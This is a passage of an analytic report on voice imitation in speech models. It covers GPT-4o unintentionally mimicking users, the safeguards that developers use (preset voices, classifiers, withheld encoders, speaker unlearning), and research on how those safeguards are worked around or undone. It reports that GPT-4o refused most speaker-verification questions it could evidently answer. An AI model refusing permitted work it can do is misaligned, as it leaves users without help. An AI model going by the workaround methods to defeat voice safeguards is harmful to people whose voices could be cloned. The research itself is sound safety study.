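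Later tests by other researchers provide some of the missing evidence. *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models in Southeast Asian languages, and one task was to decide whether two clips came from the same person. With English instructions, GPT-4o scored 14.49 out of 100, compared with 58.01 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liao and colleagues inspected the errors and found that GPT-4o had refused 89.5% of the questions and answered the other 10.5% correctly. The benchmark has 7,827 such questions, so if these percentages apply to all of them, GPT-4o answered about 800 questions without a mistake.

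Luck cannot explain that, and Liao and colleagues suggest that safety training against speaker identification caused the refusals. If refusals had counted as mistakes, GPT-4o would have ranked last of the 15 models at a task it can evidently do. But the questions it answered may have been the easy ones, such as pairs in which the two speakers sounded nothing alike, so 100% is not an estimate of its accuracy on the rest. Matching two clips is also easier in one respect than naming a person, because the model only has to compare voices in its input, not connect a voice with a name it learned in training. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o can still compare voices, but not whether it can name anyone.

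The refusals also seem to depend on how someone asks. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) tested the model on two versions of the same-speaker task, taken from different test collections. GPT-4o tended to refuse one and answer the other, although the underlying task was the same. One would expect this if post-training had taught the model to refuse certain forms of request but left its ability to compare voices intact. The model also refused many requests to separate overlapping speakers, which would require it to reproduce speech in voices other than its presets. The paper attributes those refusals to caution about copyrighted material, but this is a conjecture.

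Refusal works for identification because a user has to ask the model to identify someone. Nobody asked for the voice in the "No!" clip, so the model had no request to refuse, and OpenAI had to control which voice the model used in every reply.

### What may have set off the imitation

Explanations for the clip fall into three partly overlapping groups. One is that the model failed to separate the user's turn from its own. GPT-4o processes a conversation as one long sequence and generates a continuation. If the signs that it is now the assistant's turn are weak or missing, a likely continuation is more speech from the user, in the user's voice. This would explain why the model in the clip seems to take over the user's side of the conversation as well as changing its voice.

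OpenAI offers some support for this in a footnote to the web version of the card. It reports that some instances correlated with short, often inaudible user messages, which tend to occur when someone is using the phone hands-free while driving or coughs. OpenAI adds that live audio involves more turns than a text chat, and that these turns are more often cut short or malformed. The older design may have produced such turns because, according to OpenAI's announcement of a later voice model, *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), it detected the end of a turn by silence and could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end. However, the correlation covers only some instances and does not establish a cause, and OpenAI does not connect the footnote to the published clip.

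Outside commentators guessed at a different role for noise, and their explanation spread in the press. According to heise online, the technology site Ars Technica suspected that background sounds such as traffic or birdsong might act on the model like a prompt injection, an input that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. Futurism repeated the idea, suggesting that noise could lead ChatGPT to treat the user's voice as relevant and so to clone it. In OpenAI's account, noise matters because it leaves the model with an almost empty turn, and nothing in the system card suggests that it acts like an instruction. OpenAI does report anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions weaken the model's safety behaviour in general, which is compatible with either explanation.

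The remaining explanation is that the imitation is left over from pre-training. The card does not say so, but other speech models learn to imitate voices at that stage. This would explain why GPT-4o can imitate a user, but not why it did so at a particular moment. It is compatible with the first explanation. If both are right, pre-training gives the model the ability, post-training normally directs it to imitate the sample in the system message, and a malformed turn occasionally disrupts this.

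OpenAI could distinguish these possibilities by experimenting on the bare model. It could take many recorded conversations, shorten or mute the user's last turn in some, add noise to a complete last turn in others, and leave the rest unchanged. If lost boundaries cause the imitation, the shortened and muted turns should make it more frequent even without noise. If noise acts as a prompt, some sounds should have the same effect even when the user's turn is complete and clear.

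### Reports from the released product

People have reported similar events in OpenAI's released product, where the classifier should have prevented them. In *Advanced voice mode cloned my voice and replied to itself as me*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes this happening and says a recording captures it a minute and a half into the conversation. Another user in the thread reports that ChatGPT said something in their voice that they had never said. Nobody appears to have verified either report.

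If these reports are accurate, the classifier's recall may be below 1 in real use. Alternatively, the classifier may have reacted late, because it needs some speech before it can compare voices. A user might then hear a few words before it ends the conversation.

Other incidents involve the wrong voice but no imitation. TechRadar's *ChatGPT started speaking like a demon mid-conversation* describes a recording from a 2025 version of the app in which the preset voice "Sol" becomes steadily more demonic during an answer about download speeds. TechRadar could not reproduce the effect. In *Voice setting not applied consistently despite correct session.update sequence*, a developer complains that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-mini sometimes answered in a male voice after the system had confirmed a different preset, "marin". An ordinary software error could explain the male voice. But if the demon recording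 is genuine, the check either missed a large departure from the preset voice or did not classify distortion as a different speaker.

The few public reports suggest that the failure is uncommon, but they can't establish whether it happens in one conversation in a million or one in a hundred million. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. If a third of them held one spoken conversation each, a failure rate of one in a million would produce about 50 imitations a week, and most of those users would probably never write about it.

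### Later speech models

OpenAI kept using preset voices in its later speech models. In August 2025 it released gpt-realtime, a model that other companies can use to build spoken assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) lists two new voices and eight existing ones, and describes the presets as a way to keep malicious users from impersonating people. It mentions classifiers that can halt a conversation over harmful content, but gives no new results on voice imitation. OpenAI announced GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026 in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026).

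GPT-Live, which became ChatGPT's standard voice model in July 2026, is full-duplex: it listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. This may remove one suspected trigger, because the model no longer has to treat every silence as the end of a turn. But it also receives the user's voice while generating its own, which gives it more opportunity to mix up the two. Testing is needed to determine which effect is larger.

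OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes testing that came closer to the bare model than the company's 2024 testing did. Red teamers worked without any system-level protections, which would include a voice classifier, and they began with a version that had received no safety training. They examined impersonation among other risks. OpenAI reports that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default", so it focused on other problems, such as sexual content and self-harm.

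This is better evidence about the model than a filter's recall, and it may mean that GPT-Live imitates people less readily than GPT-4o did. But "compliant" could describe a model that declines requests to clone a voice, one that tries and does it badly, or one that never leaves its preset voices. A version without safety training may also have already learned to speak in the preset voices, if OpenAI counts that as ordinary product training. The card doesn't report how many attempts were made or how often unintended imitation occurred, and its numerical tests concern disallowed content. Testers who ask a model to clone a voice may also never encounter imitation that occurs without a request, such as when somebody coughs.

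OpenAI describes the released product more cautiously, saying that GPT-Live has predefined voices and safeguards to prevent it from imitating a real person. It does not specify the safeguards. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has also added SynthID, an inaudible watermark, to supported audio from the model. The watermark can help someone establish afterwards that a recording is synthetic, but it does not stop the model from producing the recording.

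OpenAI now also sells voices beyond its standard set. Its notes for developers describe improved stability for "Custom Voices" in its smaller speech models, and *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) directs customers who want one to OpenAI's sales staff, who explain the eligibility rules. If a custom voice works through a sample in the input, as GPT-4o's presets apparently did, OpenAI is selling controlled access to the ability that it keeps ordinary users from reaching. If it works through fine-tuning, it is not evidence about imitation from context. In either case, the restriction is partly a decision about who may use the feature, which OpenAI can change without retraining anything.

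Outsiders can't settle these questions for GPT-4o or GPT-Live, because they can't access the weights or switch off whatever checks surround the model. They can test Moshi more freely, an earlier full-duplex model that the laboratory Kyutai built and made available for download. *Moshi* (2024) describes it as the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model. A researcher can run it without a voice classifier, feed it thousands of conversations with coughs and half-finished sentences, and count how often it answers in the wrong voice.

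## Speech models released without their voice encoder

A developer that publishes a speech model's weights can still limit voice cloning by withholding part of the system. Many voice-cloning systems contain an encoder, which turns a recording into a compact description of the voice, and a generator, which produces speech from that description and a text. If the developer publishes only the generator and a set of encoded voices, users can generate any speech in those voices but have no ready way to add another. The developer cannot rely on a classifier to block imitation, because anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out.

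The encoder E turns a recording a into an encoded voice v = E(a), and the generator G turns a text x into speech G(x, v) in that voice. The developer releases G and a fixed list of encoded voices v₁, …, vₙ, but not E. The developer does not alter G's weights, so G keeps everything it learned about speaking in the voice it is given. Someone who obtained E could therefore imitate new speakers without any further training. Withholding E suppresses this capability rather than removing it, and works only as long as nobody outside the developer has E or a substitute for it.

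### Kyutai's two decisions

Kyutai began its text-to-speech system as an internal tool while developing Moshi, and published it in July 2025 as Kyutai TTS. The full system can copy a speaker's voice, intonation, mannerisms and recording quality from a 10-second sample. Kyutai withheld the encoder, which it calls the voice embedding model. It said in its announcement that this was to prevent abuse by ensuring that users could clone voices only with the speaker's consent.

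Kyutai also considered watermarking the speech. It decided against this because users of an open model can easily switch a watermark off, and because existing systems' watermarks did not survive compression by an audio codec in its early experiments. Kyutai preferred to restrict cloning to voices it had encoded itself.

The generator imitated voices well. On news articles in English and French, the full system scored 77.1 and 78.7 for speaker similarity, compared with 57.4 and 63.8 for ElevenLabs Multilingual v2. Kyutai mentions no retraining before the release, so the public generator presumably has the same skill. But withholding the encoder seems to have done little to limit voice cloning overall, because people could have used CSM, a Sesame model with public weights that scored 82.5 in English in the same comparison.

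Kyutai supplies hundreds of encoded voices from research collections and volunteers. Its voice donation project ran from June 2025 to February 2026, and 228 of the 374 submissions passed verification. Kyutai also lists a 1940 voice sample of Charles de Gaulle, which it assumes to be in the public domain. Public domain status would resolve only the copyright question, and de Gaulle could not have consented to this use of his voice.

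Withholding the encoder protects only people whose voices are not on the list. Kyutai warns volunteers in the *Privacy Policy* for the donation project that it has limited means of enforcing its rules once a voice is public. It advises anyone who objects to harmful replication of their voice not to consent.

Six months later, Kyutai allowed cloning with Pocket TTS, a 100-million-parameter model released in January 2026 that runs on a laptop CPU. On its *Text-to-speech* page, Kyutai tells users that they can clone a voice from any audio sample when they run the model locally. Five seconds of audio are enough, according to *Meet Pocket TTS* (Harvey, 2026). The software can also save an encoded voice to a file and load it later without the recording. The same separation between encoding a voice and generating speech made the 2025 restriction possible.

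In its *Pocket TTS* instructions, Kyutai prohibits voice cloning without "explicit and lawful consent" and disclaims liability for misuse, but it does not explain there why it dropped the earlier restriction. It may have decided that withholding an encoder achieved little when other public models could clone voices, but that is a guess. Kyutai still keeps some restrictions. Its *Text-To-Speech* collection also includes a version of Pocket TTS without cloning, and a Hacker News commenter quoted a message telling users to accept terms and log in if they wanted the version with cloning. Such terms may deter some people, but they do not technically prevent anyone who accepts them from cloning a stranger's voice.

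### What Mistral withheld from Voxtral TTS

In March 2026, Mistral similarly released Voxtral TTS without the encoder half of its codec. *Voxtral TTS* describes how, in every pre-training example, the generator was given a voice sample and had to produce speech for new words. Leaving the encoder out of the download does not undo this training.

Mistral's announcement, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026), offers open weights "with several reference voices" but doesn't mention a missing encoder or a reason for leaving one out. *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its software, says the public weights lack the encoder, so requests that include a new voice sample fail and only the preset voices work. Mistral says the codec has about 300 million of the system's roughly 4.1 billion parameters and describes its encoder and decoder as symmetric, which would put the encoder at around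 4% of the total.

Mistral may share Kyutai's concern about consent, but it also has a commercial reason to withhold the encoder. Its sales page, *Speech intelligence that passes the human test*, offers voice cloning from a three-second sample and promises "full control over every component in the pipeline", which the open weights alone cannot provide. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that customers can create their own voices only on Mistral's platform, and that the licence for the open weights excludes commercial use.

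Outsiders have already worked around a missing encoder in at least one public speech model.

### Teaching Qwen3-Omni new voices

In Qwen3-Omni, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that answers in speech, the unreleased encoder had a different role. A language model called the Thinker writes the answer, and a smaller model, the Talker, turns the text and the Thinker's internal activations into audio tokens. The Talker uses preset voices, without a sample from the user. Qwen had used the encoder to convert training recordings into the tokens that the Talker learned to predict. Without it, outsiders could not be sure of preparing matching tokens to fine-tune the Talker on a new voice. People publicly asked about the encoder several times between October 2025 and June 2026 but received no official answer, so it is unclear whether Qwen meant the omission as a safeguard.

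Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, found that the labels were consistent with a public codec. One of Chen's tests, however, could not identify which labels a decoder had been trained on. Qwen's decoder appeared to favour the public codec over every altered version of it, but so did three decoders that Chen trained on labels of known origin, including one trained only on altered labels.

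A more reliable test compared how well the Talker predicted different sets of labels. When Chen tried it on models trained with known labels, they predicted their own labels better than the others, by a margin about 40 times the random variation between training runs. This supports the conclusion that Qwen's encoder behaves like the public one, although its weights could still differ.

Chen then used LoRA to teach the Talker two voices at once, a Chinese speaker and an English speaker, using about 23 minutes of recordings for each. On sentences outside the training data, speaker similarity averaged 0.969 for the Chinese voice and 0.958 for the English one. For speakers in a later experiment, real recordings of the same person scored between 0.953 and 0.970 when compared with each other. With only 2.5 minutes of training data per speaker, the two voices still scored 0.968 and 0.955. Using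 less data mainly made the speech less clear, raising a speech recogniser's error rate from 3–4% to nearly 6% in both languages.

The fine-tuning also changed voices that Chen had not meant to change. Qwen's presets Chelsie and Aiden began to speak in the new voices, with similarity scores of 0.98 and 0.97 to those voices, because all the voices share the parts of the Talker that the LoRA adjusted.

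The new English voice was also unstable. When Chen typed the questions, the answers had an average similarity of 0.995 to that voice's typical answer, but with spoken English questions the average fell to 0.81 and the answers took on the Chinese speaker's voice. The original model kept its preset voice when given the same spoken questions, so the fine-tuning must have caused the change.

The 0.81 shows that two clearly different voices can score about 0.8 on this measure, which leaves a narrow range between different speakers and a perfect match. The measure barely separates the Chinese speaker from Chelsie, the preset from which that voice started. The high Chinese score is therefore weak evidence that the Talker learned the new voice, and the English result is more informative.

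Chen suspects that training on one speaker per language made the LoRA tie the voice more to the language of the prompt than to the selected speaker. Training on two women and two men per language, with 400 steps for each speaker, removed the drift. Similarity to the speakers' own recordings was then 0.983 for spoken questions and 0.989 for typed ones.

The fine-tuned Talker may instead have been copying the questioner's voice. The original model had read the questions aloud in a preset voice, and if that voice was Chelsie, an imitation of it would score as very similar to the Chinese speaker. Chen's explanation fits the other results better. When the training data included one woman and one man per language, only the woman's English voice drifted, but a model that copied the questioner would probably have changed the man's voice too. Asking the same questions in several clearly different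 voices would show which explanation is right, because an imitating model's voice would change with the questioner's.

### Learning a voice and imitating one from context

If 2.5 minutes of speech are enough to teach Qwen3-Omni a voice, the model could probably already produce many different voices. But to imitate a voice from context, it must also work out from a recording which voice to produce, and Chen's results do not show that it could already do this.

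Fine-tuning can do this second part of the work for the model. Imitation requires a rule that turns any recording a into a suitable voice v, but fine-tuning on one speaker only has to find a single v, or change the weights so that the generator produces that voice by default. A model that cannot use a recording to set its output voice could therefore still learn new voices quickly through fine-tuning.

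Commercial systems offer the two methods separately. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish text-to-speech system, uses "instant clone" for imitating a voice from context and "professional clone" for training a LoRA on one to five minutes of speech. Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) makes the same distinction. Both systems support both methods, so they do not show that a model can have one ability without the other. But instant cloning in these systems works without a LoRA, so a successful LoRA is a poor test of it.

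For Kyutai TTS and Voxtral TTS there is no need to infer imitation from fine-tuning. Their developers measured it directly, by giving the full systems samples of new speakers. Chen did not run such a test on Qwen3-Omni. It would leave the weights unchanged, have many unfamiliar people ask the same questions aloud, and calculate for each person

Δ = similarity of the answer to the questioner − average similarity of the answer to the other questioners

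If the questioner's voice doesn't affect the Talker's output, Δ should average about zero across the group. A consistently positive Δ would show imitation from context. The subtraction is needed because even a stranger's voice can score 0.8. The test should include requests to copy the voice as well as ordinary questions, since a model may be able to imitate a voice but normally use its preset voice.

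The form of the input can greatly affect such a test. *Alania-2* first had its model continue a speech sample, as VALL-E does. With samples of 20 seconds or longer, the model skipped about half of every text. The paper then used the sample only as a guide to the voice, without its transcript, and added checks on each piece of output. Over 200 test runs, skipped words fell from 21.9% to 1.7%, and the paper reports no loss of speaker identity. A tester who had tried only the original form and discarded garbled speech would have underestimated the model.

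To test whether fast learning is evidence of a hidden ability to imitate, researchers could train a comparable Talker on thousands of speakers, giving it each speaker's identity as a label. This control could produce many voices but would have had little reason to infer them from sound. After confirming that its Δ is near zero, researchers would fine-tune it on the same 2.5 minutes of speech. If it learned the new voice as quickly as Qwen3-Omni did, Chen's result would be no evidence of a hidden ability to imitate. If it needed far more data, Chen's result would be indirect evidence of one, but measuring Δ on the original model would still be more convincing.

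## Making Voicebox forget ten speakers

Withholding an encoder restricts voice cloning for everyone. A person who objects to being imitated needs a model that can imitate other people but not them. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to produce one by further training Voicebox, which fills gaps in speech using the surrounding audio. They wanted it to forget ten of the roughly 7,000 speakers in its training data.

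When the model receives a recording of one of the ten speakers and a new text, it should speak the text clearly in some other voice. It should still imitate everyone else as well as it did before. Kim and colleagues also wanted the replacement voice to vary. If the model always disguised a forgotten speaker the same way, say by raising the pitch, a user could recover the original voice by lowering it.

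### Finding a replacement voice

Training a model to do this requires examples of the desired output, which are hard to get. Voicebox learns from speech whose transcript is aligned with the audio frame by frame, so teaching it to respond to a forget speaker's recording in another voice would require a recording of someone else saying the same words with exactly the same timing.

Kim and colleagues tried two ways around this. One, Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU), joins a recording of a forget speaker to one of a retain speaker, hides the retain speaker's part and trains the model to fill it in. The model learns to follow a forgotten voice with a different one. But the gap has to cover the whole second recording, so the model has audio on only one side of it, whereas Voicebox normally uses audio on both sides. A gap in the middle of the joined recording would leave audio on both sides, but it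 might teach the model unnatural jumps in pace and rhythm.

In Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), the original model supplies the missing examples. When Voicebox receives a text without a voice sample, it speaks in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from, so the voice differs from run to run. A training step on a forget speaker goes as follows:

1. Take a recording x_f of the forget speaker and its transcript y.
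2. Have a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, speak y without access to x_f.
3. Give the model in training both y and the visible part of x_f, and adjust its weights so that it produces the teacher's speech.

For retain speakers, training continues as in pre-training, with the real recording as the target. The combined loss is

L = λ · L_retain + (1 − λ) · L_forget, with λ = 0.2

The forget loss therefore has four times the weight of the retain loss, although only about 20% of the training examples came from forget speakers.

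One can work out what this training rewards. Voicebox minimises a squared error, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the targets that are possible given the input. Since the teacher had no access to x_f, the voice in x_f contains no information about the target. The model does best by ignoring it. With perfect training, the result would be

unlearned(x, y) = original(y) if x is a recording of one of the ten speakers
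unlearned(x, y) = original(x, y) otherwise

To follow this rule, the model has to detect whether a recording comes from one of the ten speakers, so the training rewards it for recognising the people it is supposed to forget.

### Design and results

Kim and colleagues trained their own copy of Voicebox for 500,000 steps on LibriHeavy, a collection of 50,000 hours of English audiobooks. They picked the ten speakers at random from those with a moderate amount of audio. The ten averaged about 20 minutes each, of which the team kept about five minutes for testing. They then ran TGU and SGU for 145,000 steps.

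In the tests, the model received three seconds of a speaker's voice and a new text. To test retention, Kim and colleagues used speakers from another audiobook collection, LibriSpeech, none of whom appear in LibriHeavy. The retain scores therefore measure how well the model imitates speakers it was not trained on.

They compared their two methods with exact unlearning, gradient ascent, fine-tuning and KL maximisation. Fine-tuning continued to train the original model on everyone except the ten speakers. KL maximisation pushed the model's output for those ten away from the original model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and kept the two models' outputs close for everyone else.

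| Model | Forget similarity | Retain similarity | Forget word error rate | Retain word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Exact unlearning | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| KL maximisation | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 5.2% |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
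| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

For comparison, Kim and colleagues scored pairs of real recordings from LibriSpeech. Pairs by different speakers averaged 0.09, with the middle half between 0.02 and 0.17, and pairs by the same speaker averaged 0.66. TGU therefore lowered the similarity for forgotten speakers to the upper part of the normal range for two different people, while making the model only slightly worse at imitating strangers.

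Listeners' ratings showed the same pattern. Twenty-five people rated how similar the generated voice was to the sample, on a scale from 1 to 5. For forget speakers, the average fell from 4.44 with the original model to 1.28 with TGU. For retain speakers, it rose from 4.47 to 4.67. SGU was almost as effective on forget speakers, at 1.45, but it lowered the average for retain speakers to 3.12.

This is a strong result as a test of normal behaviour, but it doesn't show what happened to the underlying ability. The exact-unlearning row is more helpful for that.

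### Retraining without the ten speakers

The retrained model was never trained on recordings of the ten speakers, yet it imitated them with a similarity of 0.687, slightly above the average for two real recordings of the same person. By the usual standard of machine unlearning, this model has forgotten the ten speakers perfectly, but anyone with three seconds of their speech can still use it to clone their voices.

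Even the small drop from 0.708 overstates what the model lost. Retain similarity also fell slightly, from 0.649 to 0.643, although the retain speakers were absent from both training sets. If that difference comes from ordinary variation between training runs, the loss specific to the ten speakers is

(0.708 − 0.687) − (0.649 − 0.643) = 0.015

The original model scored 0.059 higher for the ten speakers than for the LibriSpeech speakers. The retrained model, which had trained on neither group, still scored 0.044 higher for the ten, so most of the gap must come from the voices or the recordings. Kim and colleagues retrained only once, so the remaining 0.015 may be chance. In any case, having someone's recordings in the training data contributed very little to the model's ability to imitate them.

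The retrained model is therefore the wrong standard of success for this ability. If an evaluator scored each method by how close its forget similarity came to the retrained model's, the original model would be 0.021 away and TGU 0.518 away, so leaving the model unchanged would score far better than using TGU. This score would measure whether the model still depends on certain recordings, but the person who asked to be forgotten presumably cares whether it can speak in their voice.

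Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, likewise conclude that removing training examples is not enough. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues more generally that knowledge a model has lost, or never had, can enter through its prompt, even after exact unlearning. With a language model, someone would have to write the missing knowledge into the prompt, but a voice-cloning system receives it with every request because a voice sample is its normal input.

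Kim and colleagues also trained the model to forget a speaker from a different collection, LibriTTS, who was not in the pre-training data. Similarity fell from 0.678 to 0.186 with TGU and to 0.157 with SGU. This result contradicts Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), who say in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* that existing methods are limited to speakers in the training set.

It is odd to call this unlearning, because the model had learned nothing about that speaker before the procedure. The procedure added enough information to the weights for the model to treat that person's voice differently from others. It also required recordings of the speaker, so anyone who opts out this way has to give the developer voice data it may not have had before.

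### Why gradient ascent and KL maximisation failed

Gradient ascent and KL maximisation both push the model away from certain outputs without giving it a target. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its squared error on the forget speakers, which has no maximum because predictions can always get worse. Kim and colleagues report that the gradients for the forget set grew without bound in both methods, even at the very low learning rate they chose after a search.

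The error is also large whether the model produces clear speech in the wrong voice or unintelligible sound, so maximising it doesn't favour clear speech. Pre-training has entangled a speaker's voice with the words, so training the model away from the voice also damages the words. Gradient ascent also had no retain examples to preserve the model's other behaviour. It reduced similarity to 0.402 for the ten speakers and 0.437 for strangers, and more than doubled the word error rate for both.

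KL maximisation did include retain examples, and its damage was more selective. Its forget similarity of 0.179 is nearly as low as TGU's. But the speech recogniser got 47.2% of the words wrong, and Kim and colleagues infer that the model had learned to produce noise for forget speakers. Noise doesn't resemble anyone's voice, so a low similarity score is a good result only if the output is still speech.

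TGU avoids the problem because its forget loss has a minimum that the model can reach while still producing normal speech. Lertpetchpun and colleagues had a related problem with another speech model. They added a loss that pushed the output away from forgotten voices, but it also made the speech less intelligible.

### Measuring whether the replacement voice is random

Low similarity and clear speech still leave open whether the replacement voice varies. Kim and colleagues introduced a score for this, speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting or spk-ZRF. For each test item, the unlearned model speaks a text after receiving a voice sample, and the original model speaks the same text without one. A speaker-recognition network turns both outputs into embeddings, and a softmax function turns each embedding into a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. If P and Q are the two lists and M is their average,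 their Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they differ. The final score is

spk-ZRF = 1 − average JSD over all test items

Kim and colleagues interpret a score near 1 to mean that the voice is about as random as those the original model generates without a sample. On forget speakers, TGU scored 0.871, SGU 0.866 and the original model 0.846. KL maximisation scored lowest, at 0.810, which is consistent with it producing the same kind of noise each time. On retain speakers, TGU and the original model both scored 0.857.

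The original model imitates the ten speakers closely and still scores 0.846, so going from imitation to supposed randomness improves the score by only 0.025.

A more serious problem is that spk-ZRF compares each output with one random voice and never compares the model's outputs with each other. Jensen–Shannon divergence is convex, which means that averaging can only reduce it. If P varies independently of Q and P̄ is the average of P, then

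E[JSD(P, Q)] ≥ E[JSD(P̄, Q)]

A model that always answered in one voice with the profile P̄ would therefore score at least as well as one that chose its voices at random, even though Kim and colleagues wanted to rule out a single fixed voice. The score can help detect strange outputs, such as noise, but it can't show that the voice varies.

The paper's plot of speaker embeddings is better evidence. For eight forget speakers, the voices that TGU and SGU produced are mixed together, regardless of whose sample the model received. For eight retain speakers, TGU's outputs form separate clusters around the right person. A more direct test would be to give the model the same sample many times and measure how much its outputs differ.

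### The recovery experiment

Kim and colleagues also tested whether somebody could undo the unlearning. They fine-tuned the TGU model on recordings of all ten forgotten speakers, once with an average of 15 minutes per speaker and once with one minute.

| Model | Steps | Forget similarity | Retain similarity | Retain word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| TGU | – | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.5% |
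| TGU, then 15 minutes per speaker | 36,250 | 0.735 | 0.303 | 4.23% |
| TGU, then 1 minute per speaker | 14,500 | 0.162 | 0.226 | 4.61% |

After fine-tuning on 15 minutes of audio per speaker, the model imitated the forgotten voices more closely than the original model had. Kim and colleagues do not count this as recovery, because the model could no longer imitate other people. They argue that fine-tuning had created a new text-to-speech model for those ten voices, and that an attacker with that much audio could have done the same with any ordinary speech model. They conclude from the one-minute run that cloning someone's voice from a short sample, as in telephone fraud, would not be feasible.

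Part of this is plausible. *Residual Adapters for Few-Shot Text-to-Speech Speaker Adaptation* (Morioka, Zen and colleagues, 2022) started from a Google model that could reproduce 31 professional speakers by label but could not copy a voice from a sample. Fine-tuning most of the model's weights on 30 minutes of a new speaker raised cosine similarity to about 0.8 on the paper's measure, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for a different speaker of the same sex. A forget similarity of 0.735 after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the unlearned model had kept anything.

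But the loss of general imitation doesn't support Kim and colleagues' reading either. Before the fine-tuning, the TGU model could imitate strangers with a similarity of 0.631. The fine-tuning used only the ten forgotten speakers, with no retain data to preserve imitation of anyone else, and after 36,250 steps the similarity had fallen to 0.303. The same fine-tuning might well have had this effect on the original model. Kim and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so their results don't show that the earlier unlearning caused the fall.

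Their criterion is also stricter than an attacker's. They ask whether the original model has been fully recovered, but someone who wants to impersonate one of the ten speakers only needs the model to imitate that speaker.

In the one-minute run, similarity for strangers dropped to 0.226, so the model had largely stopped imitating anyone. Because this recovery attempt damaged the model, it provides little evidence about whether the ability to imitate the ten speakers was still there beforehand. The run also differed from the other in both audio and number of steps, so it is unclear which caused the different result.

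Speech models that were never made to forget anything can deteriorate in the same way. According to *Guided-TTS 2* (2022), a model that overfits to a single short recording loses the pronunciation it learned from its larger training set. When Morioka and colleagues fine-tuned on only one minute of audio and left out the original training recordings, listeners judged the result to be the same speaker only 56% to 57% of the time, compared with 86% to 93% for 30 minutes. Another fine-tuning method, which left the original weights fixed, reached 90% to 95% with one minute. Failure with one minute of audio can therefore reflect the fine-tuning method rather than the model.

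The experiment also lacked a never-trained control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a model retrained without the forget set as the reference for language models, but a Voicebox model retrained this way already imitates the ten speakers before any fine-tuning. A better control would be a model that knows its voices only by label, as in the proposed test of Qwen3-Omni. Kim and colleagues also report only the end of each run, so even with a control, readers could not calculate how many fewer steps the unlearned model needed.

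Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the forgotten speakers out of the fine-tuning data, as Siddiqui and colleagues did with their aeroplane pictures.

### Forgetting a second speaker

Three of the same researchers later ran what amounts to such a test while studying a more practical problem. People ask to be forgotten at different times, and a company that deletes each person's recordings afterwards cannot use them again. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, therefore applied TGU to Voicebox for one speaker at a time. Each request took 10,000 steps and used no audio from the speakers already forgotten. These are the similarity scores after each request:

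| Speaker | Original | After request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten first | 0.721 | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 |
| Forgotten second | 0.674 | – | 0.198 | 0.546 |
| Forgotten third | 0.866 | – | – | 0.180 |
| Strangers | 0.649 | 0.624 | 0.563 | 0.582 |

Making Voicebox forget the second speaker restored most of its ability to imitate the first. Similarity to the first speaker's voice had fallen by 0.557, then rose by 0.448 to 0.612, recovering about 80% of the loss. In a sample of 200 pairs of real recordings, the normal range ended at 0.32 for different speakers and began at 0.46 for the same speaker, so 0.612 clearly indicates successful imitation.

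This is much better evidence of suppression than the 2025 recovery experiment. The second round of training included none of the first speaker's audio, and the model could still imitate strangers, which rules out the possibility that it had become specialised in one voice. Kim, Kang and colleagues explain that the retain loss rewards imitation in general, and nothing in the second round trained the model to keep making an exception for the first speaker.

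With SGU, by contrast, similarity for the first speaker rose only from 0.165 to 0.233 over three requests. But similarity for strangers fell from 0.479 to 0.315 over the same period, so the first speaker's similarity stayed low partly because the model was losing its ability to imitate anyone.

Kim, Kang and colleagues then developed a method called CORTIS to protect earlier exceptions. It limits each update to the 30% of weights that are most relevant to the new speaker and least relevant to earlier ones or to general imitation. It also records the main directions in which earlier requests changed the weights, as the columns of a matrix U, and removes any movement along them from each new update δ:

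δ ← δ − UUᵀδ

After five requests, none of the five speakers scored above 0.178, while strangers scored 0.527. Without the second step, the first two speakers had already returned to 0.334 and 0.397 after three requests. CORTIS makes the exceptions last longer under further unlearning, but Kim, Kang and colleagues did not test it against someone who fine-tunes the model to bring a voice back, so this durability is not evidence that the ability is gone.

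### A rule about ten voices

These results fit the rule that TGU's loss rewards, which is to imitate the voice in the sample unless it belongs to one of the ten speakers. The model keeps its general ability to imitate voices, and the training adds a list of exceptions. That would explain why the method works equally well on someone who was never in the training data, and why an exception can disappear when later training no longer enforces it.

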